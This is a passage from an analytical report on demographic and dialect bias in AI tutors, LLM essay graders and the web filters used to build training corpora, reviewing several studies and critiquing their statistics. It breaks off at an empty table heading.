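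Llama's good result may also be partly due to the simulated student being the same model, which may have made its conversations more predictable than those of the other tutors. Adding a second simulated student built on a different model would be an easy way to check this.

### Names, and a tutor with the wrong information

Llama looked less fair as a tutor when the prompt gave only the student's name. Zhao and colleagues tested the names Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon. In physics, Llama's gender gap was 0.058 when the prompt stated the student's gender and 0.141 when only the name suggested it. The gap between names that differed in both gender and ethnicity was 0.205 in physics but only 0.073 in chemistry.

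A company that tested this tutor only with stated labels would have passed it. Du and colleagues' essay results showed a similar pattern. But the tutor test used only one name for each combination of gender and ethnicity, so it has the same weakness as the test with Annie and Lakeesha. Zhao and colleagues also never stated ethnicity in a prompt, so labels and names can be compared directly only for gender.

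In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues told the simulated student its gender and told the tutor either the same gender or the opposite one. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gender gap was larger when the tutor was told the wrong gender. The gap rose from 0.073 to 0.238 for Qwen in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the tutor's beliefs about the student are a major source of bias.

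The explanation may be more complicated. Let S be the difference that comes from the simulated student behaving differently as a girl and as a boy, and T the difference that comes from the tutor's belief about the student's gender. If the two simply add, the gap between girls and boys is S + T when the tutor is right and S − T when it is wrong. The second gap can be larger than the first only if S and T have opposite signs, so S is not zero and the simulated student's behaviour also changed with its gender. This does not affect the main experiment, where the student's prompt left out its group, but it means that a simulated student can itself affect the measured gap.

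### How large a gap chance would produce

The average absolute r is above zero even for a perfectly fair tutor, because random variation makes r slightly positive for some behaviours and slightly negative for others, and dropping the signs stops these from cancelling out. Zhao and colleagues publish no baseline for a fair tutor, but an approximate one follows from the ranking test. If a tutor ignores the label, the average absolute r is about 0.92 divided by the square root of the number of questions on which the two groups' scores differ.

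| Questions with different scores | Average absolute r from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 907 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 150 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.13 |

GPT-5-mini answered only 150 questions in physics and 150 in chemistry, so its baseline there is at least 0.08. Corrective tone and mistake recognition apply only to turns that follow a student's error, and tied scores reduce the sample further. Many of the values near 0.10, including Llama's single violation, could therefore be noise. A value of 0.281 from 500 questions would be much harder to explain as noise.

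The published confidence intervals cannot show which gaps are real until Zhao and colleagues explain how they calculated them. Each interval extends from r in both directions by 0.10 plus four tenths of r's absolute value, up to a limit of 0.28, whatever the number of questions. For example, two results on revealing answers in mathematics both have an r of 0.110 and an interval from −0.034 to about 0.25, although one comes from DeepSeek's 907 problems and the other from GPT-5-mini's 272. Zhao and colleagues say that they resampled the questions, but resampling would have made the interval for the smaller set nearly twice as wide as the interval for the larger one. They count a fairness violation whenever the interval excludes zero, which here amounts to a fixed cut-off of about 0.17 for every tutor and subject.

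A direct check would be to run each tutor twice with the same label and calculate r between the two runs. Du and colleagues did something similar when they submitted unaltered essays a second time.

### The same model before and after training to teach

Two of the five tutors, Qwen2.5-7B and TutorRL-7B, share a pretraining corpus, so that corpus cannot explain a difference between them. The same was true of the two DeepSeek modes in the counselling study. TutorRL-7B is Qwen2.5-7B after further post-training by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Zhao and colleagues describe the rewards in this line of research as favouring good teaching habits, such as scaffolding and withholding answers.

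The bias in corrective tone fell from 0.294 to 0.163 in physics and from 0.159 to 0.104 in chemistry. The bias in mistake recognition rose from 0.102 to 0.165 in mathematics and from 0.150 to 0.212 in physics, but fell in chemistry. The gap by first language grew in all three subjects, from 0.069 to 0.144 in mathematics, from 0.114 to 0.177 in chemistry, and from 0.081 to 0.137 in physics. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training redistributed the bias without removing it.

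As the earlier table shows, the average over all four attributes also fell slightly, from 0.113 to 0.095, because the gaps by gender, family income and immigration shrank. "Redistributed" is a fair description of the pattern apart from this small overall improvement, which may be due to chance.

The change in tone looks different with the signs restored. These are the values for corrective tone in physics:

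| Attribute | Qwen2.5-7B | TutorRL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.512 | +0.203 |
| Family income | −0.394 | +0.182 |
| First language | +0.213 | +0.203 |
| Immigration | +0.057 | +0.064 |
| Average without signs | 0.294 | 0.163 |

The gaps by gender and family income reversed direction. In each case, TutorRL was blunter in correcting the group that Qwen had corrected more gently. Training did more than reduce an existing bias, since that would have shrunk the gaps without reversing them. The gap by first language barely changed.

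A reward for good teaching can widen a gap between groups of students because it measures average performance and does not compare groups. Suppose a tutor asks useful guiding questions in 60% of its turns, both for native English speakers and for other students. If training raises the rate to 90% for native speakers and 80% for the others, developers who look only at the average reward will see an improvement and miss the new gap of ten percentage points.

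Even if a developer carefully balances the names, jobs and pronouns in the pretraining data, later training might still open a gap by first language or reverse one by gender. The tutor therefore needs testing after the last stage of training, and again whenever the company changes the rewards. A developer could also use reinforcement learning to try to reduce these gaps, by running the same question with two different labels for the student and deducting reward when the teaching differs.

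The comparison does not rule out the pretraining corpus as a source of the gaps. The Qwen model that Zhao and colleagues tested had already been post-trained to follow instructions, so its gaps could come from either stage. They also compared only one model before training with one after it. Repeating the same training with a different random seed might have produced a different pattern of gaps, in which case the particular pattern matters less than how much it can change.

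### Who is worse off

Zhao and colleagues do not state which group a positive r favours, so readers can learn that a tutor treats immigrant and native-born students differently but not which group it treats better. The largest gap would be hard to judge even if they did. For first language, DeepSeek's r in physics was −0.632 for recognizing mistakes and +0.233 for scaffolding, so one group had its mistakes noticed more often while the other got more step-by-step help.

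Other research does show that some users are worse off. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* reports on a test of Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3, in which researchers attached a short biography of the user to factual questions. Accuracy on a truthfulness benchmark fell when the biography described a non-native English speaker, and it fell most when the user was also less educated. These models are old now, but a wrong answer is plainly worse than a right one, whereas we can't tell from r whether a softer tone is worse.

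The simulated student wrote the same fluent English whether or not the tutor's prompt described a native speaker, because its own prompt never mentioned language. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the label, but any adaptation to the label was a response to something the conversation did not show. Real English learners would misread a word or ask what a term means, and a good tutor would respond to that. Zhao and colleagues note that simulated students differ from real ones in their errors, persistence and ways of asking for help, and advise checking the results with people before drawing strong conclusions about classrooms.

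Companies can also change the model that runs a product, as MagicSchool does. *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) examined a single tutor on several underlying models. Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence of demographic bias in deployed commercial tutors. Testing one tutor on several models helps locate the source of a gap. If a gap appears with every model, the cause is likely to be the tutor's own instructions or a bias that all the models share. If it appears only with some models, the company can remove it by choosing another model, but it must then repeat the test with every update.

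No published audit of tutoring seems to include a model released in 2026. The newest tutor in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5-mini, dates from 2025, and its gaps were at least as large as those of the much smaller Qwen model.

Some companies can already measure how a gap affects students. Carnegie Learning has connected its tutor, LiveHint AI, to a platform for large randomized trials. According to Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025), a guest post from the company, this lets it measure how students' performance changes with different models and prompting strategies. The same trials could report results separately for English learners and for students from low-income families. If one model's hints helped native speakers but not English learners, the separate results would show the difference in marks.

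## Grades that depend on how a student writes

In most of the tests so far, researchers gave the model a label or a name. A teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot for grading may say nothing about the writer, but spelling, grammar and slang are cues to a student's first language, region and schooling. These cues are harder to interpret than a name because a grader sometimes has good reason to consider them in the grade.

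### One answer in four styles

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* tested whether writing style affects grades, using 60 questions: 20 mathematics questions, 20 Python programming tasks and 20 argumentative essays. The researchers wrote a correct answer to each in standard academic English and rewrote it three times, aiming to keep the content the same. One version had spelling, punctuation and grammar mistakes, one used informal language and slang (one solution ended "boom x = 4"), and one imitated a non-native speaker ("2x is becoming 8").

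Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all 240 answers from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to judge only content and added, "Do NOT penalize for informal language or non-standard English." A grader that followed these instructions would have given all four versions the same mark. The essays lost these points on average:

| Style of the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | 1.90 | 1.20 |
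| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six deductions were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of twelve was significant, the 0.40 points Qwen took off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing.

For Llama and informal essays, the researchers report an effect size of 4.25, which would be very large in most studies. But they divided the average deduction by the spread of the deductions, not the spread of the marks, so the number mainly reflects how uniform the penalty was. Marks were whole numbers, and the published figures imply that Llama took exactly two points off at least 16 of the 20 informal essays. Qwen took exactly one point off 18 of the 20 essays with non-native phrasing. The models seem to have deducted a nearly fixed number of points for style, whatever the essay argued.

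The researchers recommend limiting automated grading to subjects such as mathematics, but their evidence for this is weak. Every answer was correct, and both models gave nearly all the mathematics answers close to full marks, which left little room for bias to appear. Partly correct answers would be a harder test because the grader must judge how much the student understood. The researchers also conclude that instructions cannot prevent the bias, but every prompt contained the instructions, so the deductions might have been larger without them.

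### A gap in scores and a gap in errors

Real essays don't come in matched versions. If native speakers get higher marks than English learners, the grader may be biased or the essays may differ in quality. Researchers therefore compare the model's marks with those of trained human raters, and check whether the model's errors differ between groups. Suppose that on a six-point scale the raters give native speakers an average of 4.0 and other students 3.0. Three invented graders show how the two kinds of gap can come apart:

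| Grader | Native speakers | Other students | Gap in scores | Gap in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Grader A scores everyone half a point too low, so it reproduces the raters' gap between native speakers and other students. Grader B looks fair because the averages match, but it scores native speakers half a point too low and the others half a point too high. Grader C scores native speakers accurately and everyone else half a point too low.

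In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's scores with human raters' scores on about 5,200 essays by American middle and high school students. GPT-4o scored Black students well below Asian students on average (a standardized mean difference of 0.71). But the human raters' scores differed in the same direction, and GPT-4o's average was close to theirs for every group.

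Researchers at the testing organization ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays without any information about the writers, according to The Hechinger Report. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8, while human raters' scores averaged 3.7. Asian American students had the highest averages from both, but GPT-4o scored them about 1.1 points lower than the raters did (3.2 against 4.3), compared with about 0.9 points lower for white, Black and Hispanic students.

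GPT-4o may have produced the ETS gap without detecting which group a writer belonged to. Human raters gave a six to 732 essays, while GPT-4o gave a six to only three. A grader that pulls scores toward the middle lowers the average most for the group with the most top essays. Comparing only essays with the same human score would show whether an extra penalty remains. ETS gave GPT-4o no sample essays, while Burleigh and colleagues gave it one for each score, which may also explain why their results differ. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide* (2025) found that eight models had mostly similar error rates for Asian and non-Asian writers, with differences of up to 5% on some types of essay.

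A model with an error gap of zero can still share the raters' bias. Quinn (2022) had teachers grade a second-grader's story in two versions that differed only in the names of the writer's brother and his friend. According to The Hechinger Report, 35% of teachers rated the story at or above grade level when the brother was called Connor, compared with about 30% when he was called Dashawn. A model that copied these teachers perfectly would repeat that difference and have no error gap.

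### Guessing the writer from the essay

A model that penalizes a group without being told who belongs to it may be recognizing the group from the writing. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested this on 5,592 essays from PERSUADE, the collection that Tan and colleagues used. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay.

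GPT-4o would not guess the gender of 92% of the writers, but was right about 92% of the rest. It guessed the language background of nearly everyone and was right 82% of the time, averaged over six essay topics. Native speakers wrote 90% of the essays, so always answering "native" would have been more accurate than GPT-4o on five of the six topics. The exception was distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time on that topic, and always answering "native" would have been right 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues do not report what share of the non-native writers GPT-4o identified, which would be a better measure.

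They then compared GPT-4o's scores with those of human raters. Their regression implies these average errors, in points on the six-point scale:

| Writer | GPT-4o guessed correctly | Guessed wrongly or was unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speaker | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The errors were largest for non-native writers whom GPT-4o had recognized as non-native. The average error was negative for some topics, but Yang and colleagues do not state whether a negative error means a mark that is too low or too high. The gender gaps were close to zero.

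The scoring session did not include the guess, so the guess cannot have changed the mark. Essays with many traces of another language are easier to recognize as the work of non-native writers and may also be harder to score, which would produce the same results without any reaction to the writer's identity. The pattern also varied by topic. Recognition was associated with significantly larger errors for non-native writers on three topics and significantly smaller ones on a fourth. Five of the six topics had only 26 to 60 non-native writers. A better test would correct the language of the same essays and score them again.

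Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, found that a model trained on scored essays gave speakers of European languages higher marks than speakers of East Asian languages in the same band of English proficiency. There are only three bands, so real differences in skill within a band may explain part of the gap.

### Student profiles, music and mathematics transcripts

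In early experiments on AI grading in 2023, Warr, Oster and Isaac gave ChatGPT identical student writing with different descriptions of the writer. As Mishra (2023) recounts in *BAIS*, students described as Black and as White received similar scores, both higher than when the prompt gave no description. Students described as coming from low-income families or public schools scored lower than those described as affluent and attending elite private schools. The researchers see this as implicit racial bias, because income and type of school are linked to race in the United States. It could equally be class bias, which would fit the counselling and tutoring studies, where family income often had more effect than race. In a small later demonstration by Hardy, explicit racial labels did affect scores, with ChatGPT grading a third-grade essay higher when it was attributed to a "White" student than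 to a "Black" one.

Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *GenAI is Racist. Period*, put the racial cue in the writing itself. They used a short passage by an imaginary seventh-grader about preparing to study, with deliberate misspellings such as "focuz". The student listened to classical music in one version and to rap in the other. Five models scored each version 50 times on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Score, classical | Score, rap | Feedback grade level, classical | Feedback grade level, rap |
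|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.72 | 82.52 | 8.91 | 8.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.96 | 77.22 | 8.89 | 8.75 |
| GPT-4o | 84.70 | 83.50 | 8.04 | 7.93 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.96 | 80.84 | 9.23 | 8.32 |
| Gemini | 81.43 | 81.02 | 10.48 | 10.91 |

All five models scored the classical listener's version higher, but only GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 1.7 points was significant. Claude wrote significantly simpler feedback for the rap listener. Mishra and colleagues state that every model gave the rap listener simpler feedback, but Gemini's feedback to that student was harder.

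One word in one passage cannot show that race caused the difference. Many people think classical music helps concentration, so a model might treat it as a better answer to a question about study habits. The prompt also asked for "highly personalized feedback", which encourages the model to use every detail about the student. Testing an essay on another subject, with several pairs of genres, would distinguish between these explanations.

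In *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, UPchieve, a nonprofit whose volunteers tutor low-income students online, describes tests it ran before adding AI features. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus read transcripts of 66 tutoring sessions and estimated each student's score on a standardized, computer-scored math test that the students had also taken. UPchieve checked for an error gap by comparing the estimates with the students' actual scores rather than a human rater's opinion.

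UPchieve found no significant difference between racial groups, but it was unlikely to detect one because its published statistics suggest that the analysis covered only about 46 sessions, divided among five groups. The largest gap was for Asian students. The team noticed in the models' explanations that the models tended to accept students' statements that they were bad at mathematics as true, which could disadvantage students whose culture values modesty.

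UPchieve had also planned to rewrite the transcripts in African American English and in a mix of Spanish and English, then compare the scores. It dropped the plan because the models produced outdated stereotypes of the dialect. Before launching a feature that forecasts students' test results, it added safeguards, including using a rubric, breaking the judgement into smaller questions, and having a second model check for bias.

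### What models infer from African American English

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used matched texts, which UPchieve lacked: 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. One tweet says "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" instead of "I be". The researchers measured how likely 12 models were to describe each writer with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy", without mentioning race to the models.

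The models linked African American English to adjectives that were more negative overall than those in any survey of Americans' views of Black people, including surveys from the 1930s. They also judged speakers of the dialect to have lower IQs and matched them to less prestigious jobs. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of answers to direct questions rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The score for the dialect changed little, from −1.15 to −1.03.

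The same split appears in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, short texts in both dialects and asked yes-or-no questions. For African American English, the share of "yes" answers was 77 percentage points lower on whether the tone was professional, 69 points lower on whether the speaker was educated, and 31 points lower on whether the writer was hireable. Yet in a separate test with names, all 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with White names. Törnberg suggests that developers correct the biases that auditors can easily spot, such as a lower rating for Lakisha than for Emily, but not the models' response to dialect.

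*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same tweets as Hofmann and colleagues and found that the bias grew when a model rated both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. A teacher who asks a chatbot to rank a class's essays sets up this kind of comparison.

None of these three studies tested grading. Tweets also contain more dialect than most schoolwork. Hofmann and colleagues found that denser dialect features produced stronger stereotypes, so a student who uses one dialect form in a page of otherwise standard prose would probably face weaker stereotyping.

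### When standard English is part of the grade

Some assignments do test standard English. *Lost in Translation* (2026) includes a rubric with separate scales for vocabulary, language use and mechanics, and its top mark for language use requires "few errors in tense, agreement, and word order". Under that rubric, a deduction for a wrong verb ending is correct. The same deduction on an explanation of photosynthesis penalizes something the task does not test. Whether to deduct marks depends on the assignment's purpose, which students should know before they write.

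Style bias is harder to identify in argumentative essays, because slang can make a claim vaguer and the genre calls for a formal tone. Part of Llama's 1.90-point deduction may therefore reflect a weaker argument. Independent teachers could test this by grading both versions under the same instruction to ignore style. If they deducted 0.3 points, for example, the other 1.6 would be a penalty for style alone. The researchers instead gave each question a single human score, which assumes that rewriting did not weaken the argument. Still, the effect of lost precision should vary from essay to essay, so an almost uniform deduction of two points looks more like a penalty for informality.

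Dialect is a clearer case, because African American English has its own grammar. In the tweet about the bad dream, "be" marks something that happens regularly and is not a mistake for "am". A teacher who has taught formal written English can reasonably ask for the standard form in a report and give marks for using it. But a student's use of dialect is no reason to lower the mark for reasoning, and it is no evidence about intelligence. Törnberg's finding that 16 of the 19 models rated dialect speakers less intelligent is therefore more serious than his result for "professional", since professional tone is partly a convention about standard English. Törnberg himself sees no linguistic basis for either penalty.

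Some educators object that even an announced criterion rewards children who grew up with standard English at home. Others reply that a school that ignores the standard leaves students unprepared for employers who expect it. Separating correction from grading resolves much of this dispute, because a teacher can point out the standard form without taking off marks. If a school does grade it, the weight should be public and limited. When conventions count for 20% of a ten-point essay, a student can lose at most two points for style. Llama took almost two points off informal essays when the prompt had set that weight at zero.

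Separate marks for conventions and argument also make a grader easier to test. When a tester rewrites an essay in dialect, the conventions mark may fall, but the argument mark should stay the same. Quinn recommends standard rubrics to reduce bias in human teachers, but the models in the style study deducted points even with a rubric, so a rubric would not be enough without this test.

### How edited English could lower a grade

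The researchers in the style study attribute the deductions to the training corpus. They argue that models learn mostly from formal text, and that the informal language in their training data comes mainly from low-quality posts and reviews. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that readers praised 70% of the edited pieces in a corpus and 30% of the informal ones, perhaps because people write informal posts in a hurry. A model trained to predict readers' verdicts would be more accurate if it used style as a clue, even if slang itself has no effect on the quality of an argument. When a teacher later asks the model for a mark, it may use the same clue.

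As with the vague descriptions in the counselling study, the clue should matter most when the model has little else to judge by. A model cannot check an essay on a social issue the way it can check that x = 4 is correct. This would explain why marks changed much more for essays than for programs.

This can happen even when informal English is common, as it is in web corpora, because the example depends only on the text that surrounds the informal English. Hofmann and colleagues' results also count against rarity as the main cause. They found that larger models were better at processing African American English but showed more prejudice against its speakers. They also tested texts with random noise and texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and neither accounted for the stereotypes. They point instead to hostile material on the web, including parodies of Black speech. Adding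 more dialect text to a corpus might therefore help a model understand students without making its marks fairer.

Comparing Llama with Qwen does little to support the corpus explanation. The researchers suggest that Qwen's more multilingual training may have softened its penalty for non-native phrasing. But Qwen deducted less than Llama for every style, by 33% for non-native phrasing, 37% for informal language and 50% for grammar errors. It seems to be more lenient about style in general, not about non-native writing in particular.

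Post-training could instead explain why grades depend on style, since human raters may reward polished prose. Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggests that prejudice against dialect was present before training on human feedback, but they studied the adjectives the models associated with speakers, not grades. Running the style test on a model before and after post-training would show whether the bias in grades was also present before post-training.

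Extra training can reduce a bias whatever caused it, so a successful repair would not show the cause. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. The effect size fell for half of the 12 traits and rose for others, and the paper's lists of which traits improved do not match.

Direct evidence that the corpus causes the deduction would require changing the corpus, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with pronouns. Researchers could first count how often praise and high marks accompany informal or dialect writing in a published corpus such as OLMo's. They could then rewrite some of the praised documents in those styles without changing the content, retrain the model, and repeat the grading test. A control model would train on the corpus with unrelated edits to the same number of documents. If the deduction shrank as the share of rewritten documents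 grew, but did not shrink in the control model, that would strongly support the corpus explanation.

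## Web filters that remove text about some groups

Developers discard most of the web text they collect before training a model, which determines much of what the model can learn about dialect and informal writing. Their filters remove spam, pornography and abuse, but also a good deal of harmless text, and some groups lose more of it than others.

### From web page to training corpus

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a typical filtering sequence. The developers first removed pages based only on their addresses, using a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score for suspicious words. They then extracted the text, identified its language, removed low-quality documents, cut low-quality lines from the remaining documents, and deleted duplicates. They removed about half of the documents for not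 being in English, 24% of the rest for low quality, and 12% as duplicates.

Filters for harmful text usually take one of two forms, the simpler of which is a word list. The best-known list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", was created to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, and it includes "sex" and "porn". When Google researchers built the C4 corpus from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, they deleted every document that contained any word on this list.

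Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published C4 with and without the word-list filter. The filter cut the corpus from 395 million to 365 million documents (8%), but from 198 billion to 156 billion tokens (21%). The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, while the remaining ones averaged 427. Because one listed word is enough to delete a whole document, longer documents are more likely to be deleted. If one word in 10,000 were on the list, a 400-word post would have a 4% chance of deletion and a 4,000-word article a 33% chance, regardless of topic.

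The other form is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to score each document. The widely used Perspective API learned from forum comments that people had marked for profanity, insults, threats or attacks on identity. It gives scores from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses the threshold for removal. A filter set at 0.5 removes a document that scores 0.6, while one set at 0.9 keeps it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) note in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that Perspective is far more accurate than word rules but still flags some neutral text and reflects its annotators' values. If annotators mark dialect as rude, the filter learns to remove it, which is the same label bias found in essay graders but at an earlier stage.

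Newer classifiers replace many human labels with a model's. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 models score text from 0 to 5 for harm and used the scores to develop two filters. They gave each document the higher of the two filters' scores, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

### Whose text the C4 word list deleted

Dodge and colleagues sorted C4's documents by dialect, using a program trained on tweets and census data. The word list had deleted 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of White-aligned documents. They also grouped a sample of 100,000 deleted documents by topic. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups, and the other groups included science, medicine, law and politics.

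Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues read 50 of them and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual. By that count, most of these removals were correct, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

The dialect figures are less reliable than they seem because the program often mislabels text. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to check its labels in C4. Even among texts the program had labeled with at least 90% confidence, the annotators found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% figure therefore partly measures how often pages about hip hop were deleted.

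Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automated filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. They picked the texts with the same program, so the same doubt applies to this result. Better evidence comes from a second program that looks for grammatical features, such as the "be" that marks a regular event. It found all 17 of its features less often in C4 after the word list was applied than before.

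The text a filter keeps can be as misleading as the text it removes. Among the texts in filtered C4 that contained dialect features, the annotators judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. This fits Hofmann and colleagues' suspicion that models learn prejudice from parodies of Black speech. The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the surviving texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with each other on this question no more often than chance would predict.

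A company building a tutor might choose an "educational" corpus such as FineWeb-Edu, a selection from the web corpus FineWeb that favours educational pages. Deas and colleagues' program labelled about nine in every million FineWeb-Edu documents as African American English, compared with about 300 in every million in FineWeb. A filter that favours textbook-like text can remove nearly all the dialect, even if no rule excludes it.

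### The 2026 audit of four filters

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues compared four filters on 102,727 English pages from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They searched the pages for sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. Two filters are word lists: Hatebase, which contains racist and misogynist terms, and the C4 list, which the paper calls Shutterstock. The other two are classifiers. The developers of Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, used one, and the other, HateBERT, was trained on text from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

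| Sentences that mention | Hatebase | Shutterstock | Dolma | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 5.7% | 48.5% | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| Transgender people | 3.5% | 76.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% |
| Men | 6.0% | 47.3% | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| Women | 6.0% | 61.4% | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| Central Americans | 0.2% | 99.3% | 8.1% | 0.4% |
| Western Europeans | 15.1% | 46.4% | 29.0% | 0.0% |

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the audit does not show that the Shutterstock list deletes three quarters of all web text about transgender people. Such a rate can differ between groups that a filter treats identically. Suppose the list flags 30 of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. If the other filters flag 32 more sentences about the first group and 9 more about the second, the list accounts for 30 of 62 flagged sentences (48%)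 for the first group and 30 of 39 (77%) for the second.

The published figures also do not quite fit a base made up only of sentences flagged at least once. With that base, the four rates in each row would add up to 100% or more, but the row for cisgender people adds up to 77%.

An earlier benchmark on the same snapshot gives a clearer baseline for comparing women and men. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted all mentions of people they could match to Wikidata, a public database, and measured how many each filter removed. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonized countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. In both groups, the list removed mentions of women at almost twice the rate for men, though all four rates were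 below 5%.

Part of that gap comes from the filters working as intended, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. The benchmark has no figure for transgender people. The list probably removes more text about them, because it contains so many sexual terms, but the audit doesn't show how much more.

### Why the filters disagree about Central Americans

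Shutterstock flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, and HateBERT flagged 0.4%. The audit does not give the number of these sentences, only a minimum of 50 for each region it analysed and a total of 9,975 for all regions. There must have been at least 400, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them, and even one flagged sentence would round to a higher percentage in a smaller set.

That is enough for a stable percentage if the sentences are independent, but hundreds of them could come from a few websites that repeat the same phrases. Stranisci and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole documents when they measured how often the filters agreed. But they treated every sentence as independent when they calculated the intervals for the groups, which overstates the certainty.

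The Central American sentences probably contained sexual content. The audit also tested three guardrails, models that screen what a chatbot reads or writes, and they flagged between 66% and 99% of these sentences. Pages of adverts or video titles that list nationalities would produce this pattern. HateBERT flagged only 0.4% of them, but it flagged less than 1% of the sentences about every group. The two filters differ so much because HateBERT rarely flags anything and the other filter searches for sexual words.

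Filters can disagree about which text to remove. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark, the Dolma classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, but a second classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 36% of them. Hatebase's five most frequent matches included "married to", a common phrase in biographies that is not normally hateful. A developer's choice of filter therefore affects both which harmful text is removed and which mistakes are made.

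Developers often rely on quality filters, which keep text that resembles a trusted source, and these remove much more than toxicity filters do. One that Stranisci and Hardmeier trained to prefer Wikipedia removed between 11% and 17% of mentions, and one trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to removed between 33% and 45%. Both removed more mentions of men than of women. The Wikipedia filter also kept about 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, and the Reddit filter kept about 69%, so a quality filter cannot replace a filter for harmful text.

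### What people would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One such sentence, flagged by the Dolma classifier, explains how someone might "scrape off a tiny bit of the rough skin" to examine a wart, information a biology tutor could use.

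The 88.5% is not an overall error rate for the filters, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are more likely to be borderline than a typical flagged sentence. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, which is 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Other readers, including members of the groups mentioned, might judge the sentences differently. The students' reasons are more informative than the rate. They objected to removing 76 sentences because practical information would be lost, and 54 because a political viewpoint would be lost.

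### What filtering does to a model

Training on unfiltered web text also has drawbacks, because the web contains a great deal of abuse directed at the same groups whose harmless text the filters delete. Longpre and colleagues measured the effects of filtering by training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered corpora. Models trained without toxic documents produced less toxic text but did worse on question-answering tests. Removing low-quality documents improved test results but also led models to produce more toxic text.

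Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that toxicity filtering also made the models worse at recognizing toxic language. This matters in schools, where an AI tutor should notice when a student pastes in a bullying message.

Li and colleagues then asked whether later training changes the balance. They trained small OLMo models on C4 and added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. A moderate amount of 4chan text did not harm the models' general knowledge. They also scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100, before and after applying several methods for reducing it.

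| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
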